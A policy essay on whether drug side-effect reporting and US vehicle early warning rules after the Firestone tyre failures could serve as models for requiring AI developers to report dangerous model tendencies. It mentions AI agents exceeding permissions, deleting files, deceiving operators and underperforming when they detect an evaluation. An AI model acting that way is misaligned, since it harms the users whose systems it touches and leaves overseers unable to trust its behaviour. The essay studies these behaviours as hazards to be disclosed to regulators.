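# Drug Side-Effect and Vehicle Defect Reporting as Models for Disclosing Dangerous AI Behaviour

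## What a propensity finding is and what a reporting duty consists of

Safety reporting laws require companies to tell a government regulator about signs that their products may be dangerous. Makers of medicines and cars have worked under such laws for decades, and some of their duties begin before anyone has proved that the product is at fault. Lawmakers are now extending the idea to companies that build advanced AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, made "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, one of its eight principles. It focused on harm that arises once models are in wide use. Developers also come across propensity findings, which are evidence that a model tends to behave in a harmful way, for instance by deceiving its operators or exceeding the permissions they gave it, whether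 or not any harm has followed.

### Propensity, capability and incident

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction in roughly these words. It matters because a model can perform poorly at a task it is able to do well. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can find the most productive way of assigning staff to tasks but makes poor allocations because it favours people of a certain age or gender. A test of ability alone would not detect this tendency.

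Policy texts have only recently separated propensities from capabilities. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report signs of power-seeking, but listed them under "dangerous capabilities" alongside weapons development. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for general-purpose AI, treats capabilities and propensities as distinct sources of risk. It classes the ability to evade human oversight as a capability. Its propensities include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and discriminatory bias, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

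The mathematics differs too. In the standard model of test-taking from which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start, the chance of success at a task is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's capability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. More capability never lowers the chance. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

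$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while it lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, which are properties of the task. Suppose a model leans towards red objects and has to pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, even a slight leaning would make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds 200 dollars instead, only a strong leaning would. The same tendency can therefore cause failures in one test and none in another.

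A propensity is usually stated as a rate. Researchers collect prompts that should provoke the behaviour, run the model on them and report how often the behaviour appears. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that this rate depends on the mix of situations in the collection. The scenarios are often hypothetical questions about what the model would do, with nothing at stake. When the situations vary in difficulty, the rate can also mix up tendency with ability, since a model may seldom deceive simply because it is bad at deceiving.

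Better instruments are at an early stage. The same team steered six families of language models towards or away from four tendencies, and found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. This is decent evidence that a propensity is a property of the model rather than of the particular test. But the four tendencies were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, none of which would concern a regulator much. Romero and colleagues have since published materials for 28 tendencies, including Machiavellianism and the need for power, though neither deceiving operators nor exceeding permissions is listed separately. One language model wrote the test items and labelled each with the range of the tendency, on a seven-level scale, for which a given answer is right. A second model then judged the range without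 seeing that label. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%, so the scales are usable but rough.

An incident, by contrast, is something that happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) surveys definitions of the term and shows that they otherwise differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that lead to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts events that nearly led to harm. A tendency that has appeared only in tests meets neither definition.

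### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, adapt four stages from safety science to describe how a flaw leads to injury. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. A situation is a hazard in an environment where it could cause harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, usually because of something outside the system's control. A harm event is an event that caused harm.

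Suppose a coding agent tends to delete files it doesn't have permission to delete. This tendency is a hazard while the model is still in the laboratory, and a situation once customers are using the agent. If the agent deletes a customer's files, that is a near miss if a backup happens to exist and a harm event if not. Wei and Heim mention a real harm event in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

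A propensity therefore belongs at the start of the sequence, as a hazard. This takes some interpretation, since Wei and Heim illustrate hazards with capabilities, but a standing tendency to misbehave is a condition that enables harm. Releasing the model turns the hazard into a situation, even though the model does not change. A bad run in a sealed test environment is evidence of the hazard rather than a near miss, because nothing of value was within reach. The distinction is less clear when the test environment is connected to real systems, and usage is not settled. Wei and Heim note that some writers already call worrying test results "incidents", and Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incident and near miss among their open problems.

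The stage matters for reporting because it determines who can know about the danger. People notice an incident because it caused damage or nearly did. A hazard that has not affected anyone has to be looked for, and Wei and Heim name red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), audits and model evaluations as the means of finding it. With no patient to report a rash or driver to report a failed brake, often only the people who ran the test will know about the hazard.

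### Where findings come from

Many findings come from tests before release, in which developers, or outsiders they hire, run the model through set scenarios. Testers may adjust prompts and tools to draw out tendencies that ordinary use would seldom reveal. The results can overstate or understate these tendencies. The European Commission's Code calls for "external validity", meaning that results should be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Its definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and under-performing, in which case a reassuring result is least reliable.

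A developer's own staff may also encounter the behaviour while using a model internally. Harm does not require a release either. Wei and Heim observe that a model could injure an employee during training or testing, and that some risks, such as a model copying itself autonomously, could arise from mere possession of the model.

After release, automated monitoring takes over much of the work of detecting problems. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, slower and more thorough ones that re-examine whatever the first layer flagged, and periodic log reviews that look for patterns neither caught. People have to sort real problems from false alarms, which takes time and gets harder as the volume of alerts grows. The monitors also miss things. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, 38.3% of incidents were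 reported by humans rather than monitors. Those were production incidents in general, so the figure is weak evidence of how often monitors overlook a dangerous tendency.

The remaining source is outside researchers, and a developer can learn of a flaw in its own model by reading their work. Wei and Heim suggest that some hazards may be discoverable only by third-party experts, who may need a reporting channel separate from the one for ordinary users.

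### The parts of a reporting duty

Any duty to report must specify seven things: what triggers a report, when it is due, who files it, who receives it, what it contains, what follow-up occurs, and what penalties and protections apply. The serious-incident commitment in the European Commission's Code illustrates most of them.

The trigger is the event or knowledge that makes a report compulsory. Under the Code, the trigger is harm, such as a death, and the company need only reasonably suspect that its model led to it. Small differences in a trigger's wording can matter a great deal. Wei and Heim report that when some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, companies kept silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that removed this exemption, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

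The clock is the time allowed for reporting, and it needs a starting point as well as a length. For a death, the Code gives a company ten days from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. An alert, an engineer's confirmation and a manager's decision can fall weeks apart, so unless the rule defines which of them counts as becoming aware, companies are left to choose.

Under the Code, the company reports to the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose AI, and to national authorities where applicable. Other systems take reports from employees, users, doctors or members of the public. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient must be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them, and do so impartially. They would also share information on risks with other developers and independent experts, but would share details of how a company trains its models only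 with government.

The first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action the company wants the authorities to take. Much of that form would stay blank for a propensity finding, which has no victim and no date of injury. A useful report of such a finding would need other fields, above all the version of the model, the test conditions and the number of runs.

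Follow-up reports let a company notify the authorities before it has finished investigating. Under the Code, the company notes what it does not yet know, sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. Wei and Heim think such a phased duty may suit severe AI incidents, because the authorities hear early and the company still has time to find out what went wrong.

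Penalties and protections both create incentives to report. A mandatory system can impose civil or criminal penalties for failing to report. Protections limit what the recipient or a court may do with a report, or shield the individual who made it. The Code, for example, includes a commitment not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities. A law can combine the two by fining a company for hiding a flaw and guaranteeing that it won't be fined for having reported one.

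### Learning and accountability

How to set these parts depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish two aims. A learning system helps companies and others adapt from past events and prevent new ones. An accountability system holds somebody responsible, through corrective orders or penalties, and deters carelessness. One system can in theory serve both aims, but Wei and Heim find that few do, because the aims require conflicting designs. People tell more to a body that cannot punish them, but such a body cannot hold them to account.

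American aviation has the best-known learning system. Pilots, controllers and other staff send reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, may use the reports for enforcement only in certain cases. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975, but only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined a similar programme for rail. As an example of an accountability system, Wei and Heim cite research finding that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care once they knew they would have to report.

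They suggest building separate systems, each with one aim. That is harder for propensity findings than for air safety, because the developer usually runs the tests that could incriminate it. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear their reports will be used in court. A developer with that fear could also test less. Yet a purely voluntary scheme would depend on the goodwill of fiercely competing companies, which have been reluctant to share even basic technical information about their models. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to state the outcome they want before setting reporting thresholds. This advice matters for propensity findings because a threshold that suits learning will catch many minor flaws that no regulator would want to punish.

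### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a company has released an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision. The agent exceeds its permissions in 12 of 2,000 test runs (0.6%). Nobody is harmed. An automated monitor flags the behaviour on day 0, engineers confirm it on day 6, and managers judge it a serious flaw on day 20.

The rules that apply to the company determine whether it must tell anyone, and by what date. Three existing systems could serve as models for such rules: adverse-event reporting for medicines, early warning reporting by vehicle makers under the US TREAD Act, and the US order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The dispute over which of their features suit AI is about what should trigger a report, when it should be due, whether regulators can use the reports they receive, and whether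 companies report truthfully.

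## The drug model: report each serious case by a fixed date

In the United States, drug makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about harmful events in people who take their products. The most urgent reports each concern a single patient and are due within 15 days, whether or not anyone has shown that the drug caused the harm.

### Origins

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without any safety testing, and more than 100 people died after taking it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces American drug reporting to this disaster. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 added requirements that companies provide evidence that their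 drugs work and report adverse reactions to the FDA.

Drug trials before sale are too small to reveal rare harms. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case in a trial of 3,000 patients is $1-(1-0.0001)^{3000}$, or about 26%. Once a million people take the drug, there will be about 100 cases, but most of the doctors involved will see only one and have no reason to suspect a pattern. Collecting their reports in one place makes the pattern visible.

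### Marketed drugs

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the government's online text of section 314.80 of the federal drug regulations, sets out the duties of a company with an approved drug. It defines an adverse drug experience very broadly, as any unwelcome medical event in someone who uses a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". This includes overdoses, abuse, withdrawal and a drug's failure to work. Companies must review information about such events from any source, foreign or domestic, including unpublished scientific papers.

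Only events that are both serious and unexpected need an expedited report. An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a new or longer hospital stay, a lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. Other events can also count as serious if, in medical judgment, they endanger the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes, such as convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay. This provision partly covers near misses. But an event counts as life-threatening only if it put the patient at immediate risk of death as it actually occurred, not if it might have been fatal in a more severe form.

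An event is "unexpected" if the drug's current labelling does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. An event also counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than what the label lists. For example, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, and a stroke caused by a travelling clot is unexpected if the label mentions only strokes in general. The label serves as a public baseline of known harms, and urgent reports are those that might add to it. AI developers publish test results with some of their models, but a comparable rule for AI would need an up-to-date list of each model's known tendencies, specific enough for people to recognise a worse version of a listed tendency as new.

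The company must report "no later than 15 calendar days from initial receipt of the information". Suppose a nurse phones on 1 March to say that a patient taking the company's drug is in hospital with hepatic necrosis, and the drug's label mentions only raised liver enzymes. The report is due by 16 March, even if the company has not yet seen the medical records and the patient's heavy drinking could explain the necrosis. The 15 days start with the phone call and include any time the company spends checking the nurse's account.

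The company also doesn't have to decide whether the drug or the drinking was responsible, which one case can seldom settle. If companies could wait for proof, more patients would take the drug in the meantime, and the company, which has the most to lose, would decide when the proof was good enough. The FDA can also compare a case with reports from other companies. To make early reporting less risky for companies, the rule states that a report need not be an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company can still deny it.

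Studies of drugs already on the market are an exception. A company need not send an expedited report of an event in such a study unless it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The rule does not include a reason for the difference, but one likely reason is that researchers record illnesses systematically, including many that would have happened anyway, whereas a doctor who volunteers a report has already judged the event worth mentioning.

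After the first report, the company must investigate promptly and send a follow-up within 15 calendar days of receiving new information. If the laboratory results in the example arrive on 10 April, the follow-up is due by 25 April. A company that cannot learn more must keep a record of its failed attempts. The first report can be incomplete because the company is required to seek the missing information afterwards.

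Other firms named on the label as manufacturers, packers or distributors have the same 15-day duty. They can meet it by passing every serious case within five calendar days to the company that holds the approval, which must then comply with the rule. AI has a similar division between developers and the businesses that build products on their models. Without a similar arrangement, a business that does not understand how the model works could be the only one that knows about an event.

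A case report identifies the patient by a code, describes the event and gives the drug's dose, dates and lot number. It also records whether the reaction eased when the patient stopped the drug or took less, and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again. Both facts help show whether the drug caused the reaction, but doctors can rarely repeat a dangerous reaction on purpose. AI developers can test for causes much more easily, since they can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times.

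The company puts all other adverse events it learns of from ordinary domestic use into periodic reports. It files these every quarter for the first three years after approval, when less is known about the drug, and then once a year. Each report contains the individual cases, an analysis of them, a review of the urgent reports from the same period, and a description of what the company has done in response, such as changing the label. The FDA can require quarterly reports again later, for instance after it approves a major change to the product. An AI developer may replace a model well within three years, so a schedule copied from drug law would keep most models on quarterly reports for their whole commercial life.

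Companies must keep records of all known adverse events for ten years. The FDA can withdraw approval of a drug if its maker fails to keep records or report, which would end sales. Some reports still arrive late.

### Drugs still in trials

A separate rule applies while a company or research institution, called the sponsor, is testing an unapproved drug on people. It appears in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, where IND stands for "investigational new drug". The sponsor must notify both the FDA and every doctor who is running a trial of the drug under its supervision or with its supplies. Four kinds of information are reportable:

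- A suspected adverse reaction that is both serious and unexpected.
- Findings from population studies, pooled analyses or other clinical studies that suggest a significant risk to people exposed to the drug.
- Findings from animal or laboratory testing that suggest such a risk.
- A clinically important increase in the rate of a serious suspected reaction, compared with the rate in the trial plan or in the investigator brochure, the document that tells trial doctors what is known about the drug.

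The standard of causation for individual cases is higher than for a marketed drug, because there must be evidence to suggest that the drug caused the event. A single case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as severe liver injury is. If the event is uncommon but not typical of drug reactions, such as a torn tendon, one or more cases may be enough. If patients often suffer the event anyway, perhaps because of the disease under study, the sponsor needs an analysis showing that it happens more often among those taking the drug than in a control group. It is reasonable to require this of sponsors because they designed the trial and hold the comparison data, which the maker of a marketed drug usually lacks when it receives a report. The FDA issued the current version of the rule in *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological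 Products* (2010), which describes its aim as the submission of "relevant and useful safety information".

The deadlines also start at different points. Sponsors have 15 calendar days to report, counted from when they determine that the information qualifies. A sponsor that took two months to decide would still meet the deadline as worded if it then reported within 15 days, although the rule separately requires prompt review. Sponsors must report unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions within seven calendar days of first receiving the information, so they also have to judge within those seven days whether the evidence suggests the drug was the cause.

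The duty to report laboratory results is the closest drug law comes to requiring companies to report propensity findings. It covers "any findings from animal or in vitro testing" (in vitro means in laboratory glassware) "that suggest a significant risk in humans exposed to the drug", even if someone else did the testing. Examples are signs that the drug causes cancer, genetic mutations or birth defects, or that it damages an organ at roughly the dose people will take. The duty applies even if no patient has been harmed or has taken the drug. Whether a similar duty would work for AI models depends on how well tests predict their behaviour in use.

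"Significant risk" is vague, but the rule offers a practical way to judge it. A reportable laboratory finding would ordinarily lead to a safety-related change in the trial plan, the consent form, the investigator brochure or another part of how the trial is run. A sponsor that rewrites its consent form because of a result in rats would struggle to argue that the result was too minor to report. An inspector can check whether the sponsor made such a change.

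The duty to report a rising rate is also relevant to AI, since a propensity is usually stated as a rate. An AI version might apply if an update raised the share of test runs in which a model exceeded its permissions from a published 0.1% to 0.6%. Companies once had a similar duty to send expedited reports when reactions to a marketed drug became more frequent, but the FDA removed it (FDA, 1997). When a labelled reaction becomes more common in ordinary use, the company now includes the cases in its periodic reports.

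European Union law sets comparable deadlines for marketed drugs. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, companies report serious suspected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, and non-serious ones that occur in the Union within 90 days. The European Medicines Agency's guidance adds a shorter deadline for an "emerging safety issue", a problem that may need urgent action by regulators because of its effect on patients or on the drug's balance of benefits and risks. Companies have three working days to notify regulators after concluding that a problem qualifies, so the shortest deadline starts with a judgement about the product rather than a report of an individual patient's reaction.

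### How cases become a signal

FDA analysts look for patterns in the collected reports, and the agency's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists the potential signals they have identified. In March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces the older drug database, FAERS, and is meant to absorb the databases for all other products the agency regulates. According to FDA, the agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, and AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the new system does not change what companies have to submit. Outsiders, including plaintiffs' lawyers, can now search the reports more easily and draw their own conclusions.

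A common way to search for a signal is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for all other drugs. The following figures are constructed:

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 |

The ratio is

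$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{30/1{,}000}{500/100{,}000} = \frac{0.03}{0.005} = 6$$

The reaction makes up 3% of this drug's reports and 0.5% of other drugs' reports, a ratio of 6. Analysts commonly investigate a drug and reaction when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if the drug and reaction were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more a little less than one time in 20. Here the value is about 119, so chance is a very poor explanation.

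The drug may still not be the cause, because patients may suffer the reaction from the disease the drug treats. For example, a liver medicine will attract reports of liver failure even if it works well. Press coverage or a lawsuit can prompt people to report one reaction and ignore others, and two people may report the same case. Some reactions never reach the database, and some reports contain too little detail to interpret. These gaps affect the ratio in ways that are hard to correct.

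Reports about other drugs can also distort the ratio. Suppose another drug is notorious for the same reaction and adds 2,500 reports of it to the comparison group. Then c rises to 3,000 and the share for other drugs rises to about 2.9%. The ratio for the original drug falls from 6 to about 1, so the signal disappears even though nothing about the drug or its patients has changed.

More fundamentally, the ratio doesn't account for how many people took the drug. Thirty cases would be 3 in every 1,000 if 10,000 people took it, but 3 in every 100,000 if a million did, and the ratio would be 6 in both cases. Investigators can use the ratio to decide where to look, but not to estimate a patient's risk.

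Gailmard and colleagues accept that reports about AI would have the same weakness. To interpret the number of reports, regulators would need to know how widely a model is used and how often people give it each type of task. The ratio would also depend on developers describing failures in the same terms, and there are far fewer widely used AI models than drugs. Test results avoid part of this problem because they include the total number of runs, as in the hypothetical case of the agent that exceeded its permissions in 12 of 2,000 runs, although the tests may not resemble real use.

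Investigators still have to follow up a promising pattern case by case. A project called RADAR has brought academic researchers and regulators together to do this since 1998. Gailmard and colleagues report that it found reactions to cancer treatments and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and that its work led to changes in drug labels. This supports using reports as a source of leads, but also suggests that a regulator that only stores them will miss some harms.

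### The argument for a similar system in AI

Supporters of adverse-event reporting for AI argue that testing before release is limited for AI, as it is for drugs, because it cannot cover everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief whose authors also contributed to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argues that the most serious risks often emerge only after release. It cites social media as a warning. Platforms had no duty to monitor and report harms systematically, so policymakers knew little about those harms until they had become crises.

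Outcome-based reporting could reveal dangers that nobody had thought to list, because a regulator can require reports of events that cause material harm to life, property or financial interests without predicting how an AI system might cause them. Bommasani and colleagues present this as a central benefit. The drug rule shows that it can be done, since hospitalisation can trigger a report even for a drug invented after the rule was written.

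Reports would also narrow the gap between what companies and governments know. Gailmard and colleagues cite a public warning in 2023 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI posed biosecurity risks. The evidence came from internal studies that the public could not see. Companies already describe AI risks in filings to financial regulators, but they can keep the descriptions general. A report about a specific event gives a company less room to choose what to emphasise and gives officials facts to make their own assessment.

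One company's report may also help its competitors. Bommasani and colleagues note that a technique for defeating one language model's safeguards can often be reused against others. If a regulator passes on an anonymised account of a failure, other developers can check their own models for the same problem before it affects their customers. Drug makers have less to gain from each other's reports, because a reaction to one medicine may not occur with a chemically different one.

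Reporting costs less than licensing or constant inspection, since companies pay only when something happens and officials wait for reports to arrive, but a large reporting system can still be expensive. This matters to agencies with small budgets. The US AI Safety Institute had 10 million dollars for 2024, which Gailmard and colleagues compare with Amazon's 4 billion dollar investment in Anthropic. The FDA's old databases cost about 37 million dollars a year to run, or roughly 6 dollars a report, but that figure excludes the experts who study the cases. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that mandatory cyberattack reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits would probably be far greater, but an AI regulator with a budget like the institute's could not run a system on that scale.

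Supporters also expect that existing agencies could act on much of what they learn. The FDA can already deal with unsafe medical devices that contain AI, and the vehicle safety regulator can deal with unsafe cars. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports through these agencies' current systems where possible. Lawmakers could then create new powers where the reports revealed a gap. But there may be no obvious agency to receive a report about a general-purpose model that deceives its operators.

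These proposals have official backing, but it is narrower than the number of documents suggests. The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) recommended adverse-event reporting in November 2023 (archived in NAIAC, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues based their list of benefits on that recommendation, which some of them had helped write. Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho also worked on the California report. The three texts are best read as the developing view of an overlapping group, whose evidence comes mainly from other industries.

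### Starting with narrow, severe categories

Gailmard and colleagues advise governments to start with narrower criteria than drug reporting uses, requiring reports only of severe events such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior". They argue that broad criteria produce inconsistent reports and make the important ones hard to find, and that a short list gives an agency time to learn how to process reports. They point to the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, another safety monitoring programme, which began with a narrow set of events and expanded as its systems matured.

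Developers would have to report these events, while users and businesses further down the supply chain could voluntarily report less serious ones. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reports. In the drug system, too, manufacturers must report, while doctors and patients can choose to. Officials would review the criteria regularly and widen them when the reports justified it.

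This advice is in tension with the claim that reporting will uncover unforeseen dangers, because a tightly defined list can leave out whatever its drafters failed to imagine. Bommasani and colleagues recognise the difficulty and say that the criteria must be broad enough to cover unforeseen risks but specific enough to keep reports useful. Drug law manages this by requiring companies to eventually report every adverse event they learn of from ordinary domestic use, while applying the 15-day deadline only to the small share that are both serious and unexpected. An AI reporting system that began with severe events alone would lack the many routine reports that put the urgent ones in context.

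Some sceptics of a federal AI incident database also favour a short list. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer said that focusing on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities would strike a better balance. He also warned that reporting could lead to litigation. A representative of The Future Society, a policy organisation, replied that taking part can reduce that risk, because a company that learned from reports and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. Both can be right, since records help a company in court if they show it acted promptly, but help the people suing it if they show it left a known danger alone. The drug rule states that a report is not an admission, but this protects a company only partly, because the report can still show what the company knew and when.

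The larger problem for propensity findings is that these proposals borrow mainly from the rule for marketed drugs. Gailmard and colleagues describe a system for the period after release, in which each report follows an actual event. "Emergent malicious behavior" could include an agent that exceeded its permissions while working for a customer, but it would not clearly include the same behaviour in a sealed test, even if the developer had measured it carefully. Bommasani and colleagues go further, suggesting that a company might earn an exemption from mandatory reports by testing thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. That would reward testing, but it could leave a regulator relying on the developer's own summary, with no duty on the developer to report later problems that the tests had missed.

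In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) begin with a case that a trigger based on harm leaves out. They ask whether a laboratory that discovered a dangerous new capability in its model, or a susceptibility to manipulation, would tell the world, notify the government in confidence or quietly fix the problem before release. They propose a voluntary national reporting hub, which would give the laboratory somewhere to send the finding, but the laboratory would still decide whether to send it.

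## The TREAD Act model: send the regulator routine data before a defect is established

American vehicle and tyre makers have less choice than the laboratory in that example. Every quarter, the larger ones must send counts of complaints, warranty repairs and damage claims to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, whether or not they suspect a defect. The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000 created this system, called early warning reporting. Congress passed the Act after Firestone tyres came apart in a series of fatal crashes, about which the companies had known far more than the government.

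### The Firestone tyres

In the 1990s Firestone supplied tyres for the Ford Explorer SUV. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) traces the tyres' failures to cracks that formed at the edge of the outer of two steel belts under the tread, where bare steel met rubber, and grew over several years. Eventually the tread and outer belt could peel away at speed, and the driver could lose control, especially if a rear tyre failed. Because the cracks grew slowly, millions of tyres were on the road before the pattern became clear.

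Firestone had the most evidence. It received its first claim over such a crash in October 1993, and the first fatal crash reported to it happened in April 1995. The consumer group Public Citizen said company documents showed a large jump in claims in 1997 and 1998. But Firestone officials said the evidence was in financial reports on lawsuits, injuries and property damage, which the company's engineers did not routinely examine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firestone Memo Cites Failures in '96; Toll Rises* (2000), the trend emerged only when Ford analysed those reports in July 2000.

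Ford had evidence of its own from abroad. In July 1997 it began to receive complaints about tread separation on Explorers in Saudi Arabia and other hot countries in the Middle East, and similar complaints followed from South-East Asia and Venezuela. Firestone blamed low tyre pressure, bad repairs and long use. Ford eventually offered owners free tyres from other manufacturers, in three campaigns that NHTSA later listed:

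| Region | Start | Vehicles | Reported crashes | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | July 1999 | 6,755 | 19 | 14 |
| Malaysia and Thailand | February 2000 | 316 | 2 | 0 |
| Venezuela, Colombia and Ecuador | May 2000 | 39,324 | 50 | 31 |

Ford did not tell NHTSA about any of them until the summer of 2000.

Ford did ask whether the same thing was happening in the United States. In March 1999 it requested data from Firestone, which replied that the rate of returned tyres was "extremely low". Ford later collected 243 used tyres from 63 vehicles in the American Southwest. Firestone's staff inspected them by eye but cut open only seven, six of which had begun to separate inside. In April 2000 Firestone nevertheless told Ford that the tyres had "performed as expected". Ford was about to close its investigation when NHTSA opened one.

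NHTSA had received a warning almost two years earlier. Samuel Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, noticed a growing number of claims involving Firestone tyres. State Farm confirmed to reporters that it had alerted the agency by e-mail in July 1998 and by telephone in 1999 (Insurance Journal, 2000). Boyden said he had passed on more than 70 cases dating back to 1996 (Los Angeles Times, 2000). He told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that nobody at NHTSA had asked him for an update until April 2000. He worked with the agency on 150 or more issues a year.

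NHTSA opened its investigation on 2 May 2000, after a Houston television station had reported on the crashes. At that point it knew of 90 reports, including four deaths, while Ford's campaigns abroad involved 45 reported deaths. On 9 August Firestone announced a recall of about 14.4 million tyres. Firestone estimated that about 6.5 million of them were still on the road, according to NHTSA's *Firestone Tire Recall*.

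By March 2001, Firestone's claims database included 74 American deaths linked to the recalled tyres and similar ones. NHTSA's complaint database, which combined Firestone's claims with reports from other sources, included 192 by September of that year. The higher figure relies on what people reported and leaves out complaints that did not identify the tyre, so it could be too high or too low.

### What Congress changed

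President Clinton signed the TREAD Act on 1 November 2000, less than three months after the recall. NHTSA put it into effect in 2002 through Part 579 of the federal vehicle regulations. NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* sets out three duties, each with its own timetable:

- Every month, a manufacturer sends NHTSA its communications about defective equipment or repairs, such as notices to dealers and letters to owners.
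- Within five days of deciding to conduct a safety recall or other safety campaign in a foreign country, it sends information about the campaign.
- Every quarter, it sends early warning data.

The Act also made manufacturers criminally liable if they intentionally break the reporting rules and a defect later kills or seriously injures someone.

The foreign-campaign duty closes the gap that Ford's tyre replacements exposed. Ford began its Middle East campaign in July 1999. If the duty had existed then, NHTSA would have learned of the campaign within days of Ford's decision, roughly nine months before the agency opened its own investigation. The words "other safety campaign" matter because Ford was replacing tyres in countries that had no recall law, and could have said it was not conducting a recall. But the duty applies only once a company decides to act, so a company that received the same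 complaints and did nothing would have no campaign to report.

The monthly communications give NHTSA similar warnings about problems in the United States. NHTSA often opens an investigation after learning that a manufacturer has begun a "service campaign", offering to fix what looks like a safety problem without acknowledging a defect. The repair may be the first sign of danger that anyone outside the company sees.

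### What makers send each quarter

How much a company must report depends on what it makes and how many. The Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR Part 579* has separate sections for tyres, child seats and each main type of vehicle. Companies that make at least 5,000 cars or other light vehicles a year must report in full. That threshold was 500 until 2009, when NHTSA revised the thresholds for most vehicle types in a rule also titled *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*. Smaller vehicle makers and suppliers of original parts report only incidents involving deaths, as the trade magazine Automotive Fleet explained when the rules were new.

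The data fall into five categories. Deaths and injuries require a report on each incident that the company learns of through a claim or notice. For the other four, the company mostly sends numbers:

- Property damage claims.
- Consumer complaints.
- Warranty claims, which are requests for repair or replacement under guarantee. Tyre makers call these adjustments.
- Field reports, which are accounts of problems with products in use, from dealers and others.

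NHTSA also receives copies of some field reports, so its analysts can read descriptions of a problem as well as count reports of it. Not every manufacturer must report every category, as NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* shows, but all must report deaths.

Companies count warranty claims, complaints, property damage claims and field reports by component, using a list that NHTSA specifies. A complaint about a steering fault goes under steering, even if the company thinks the driver was to blame. The common list makes companies' counts comparable, but a new kind of fault may not fit any category on it.

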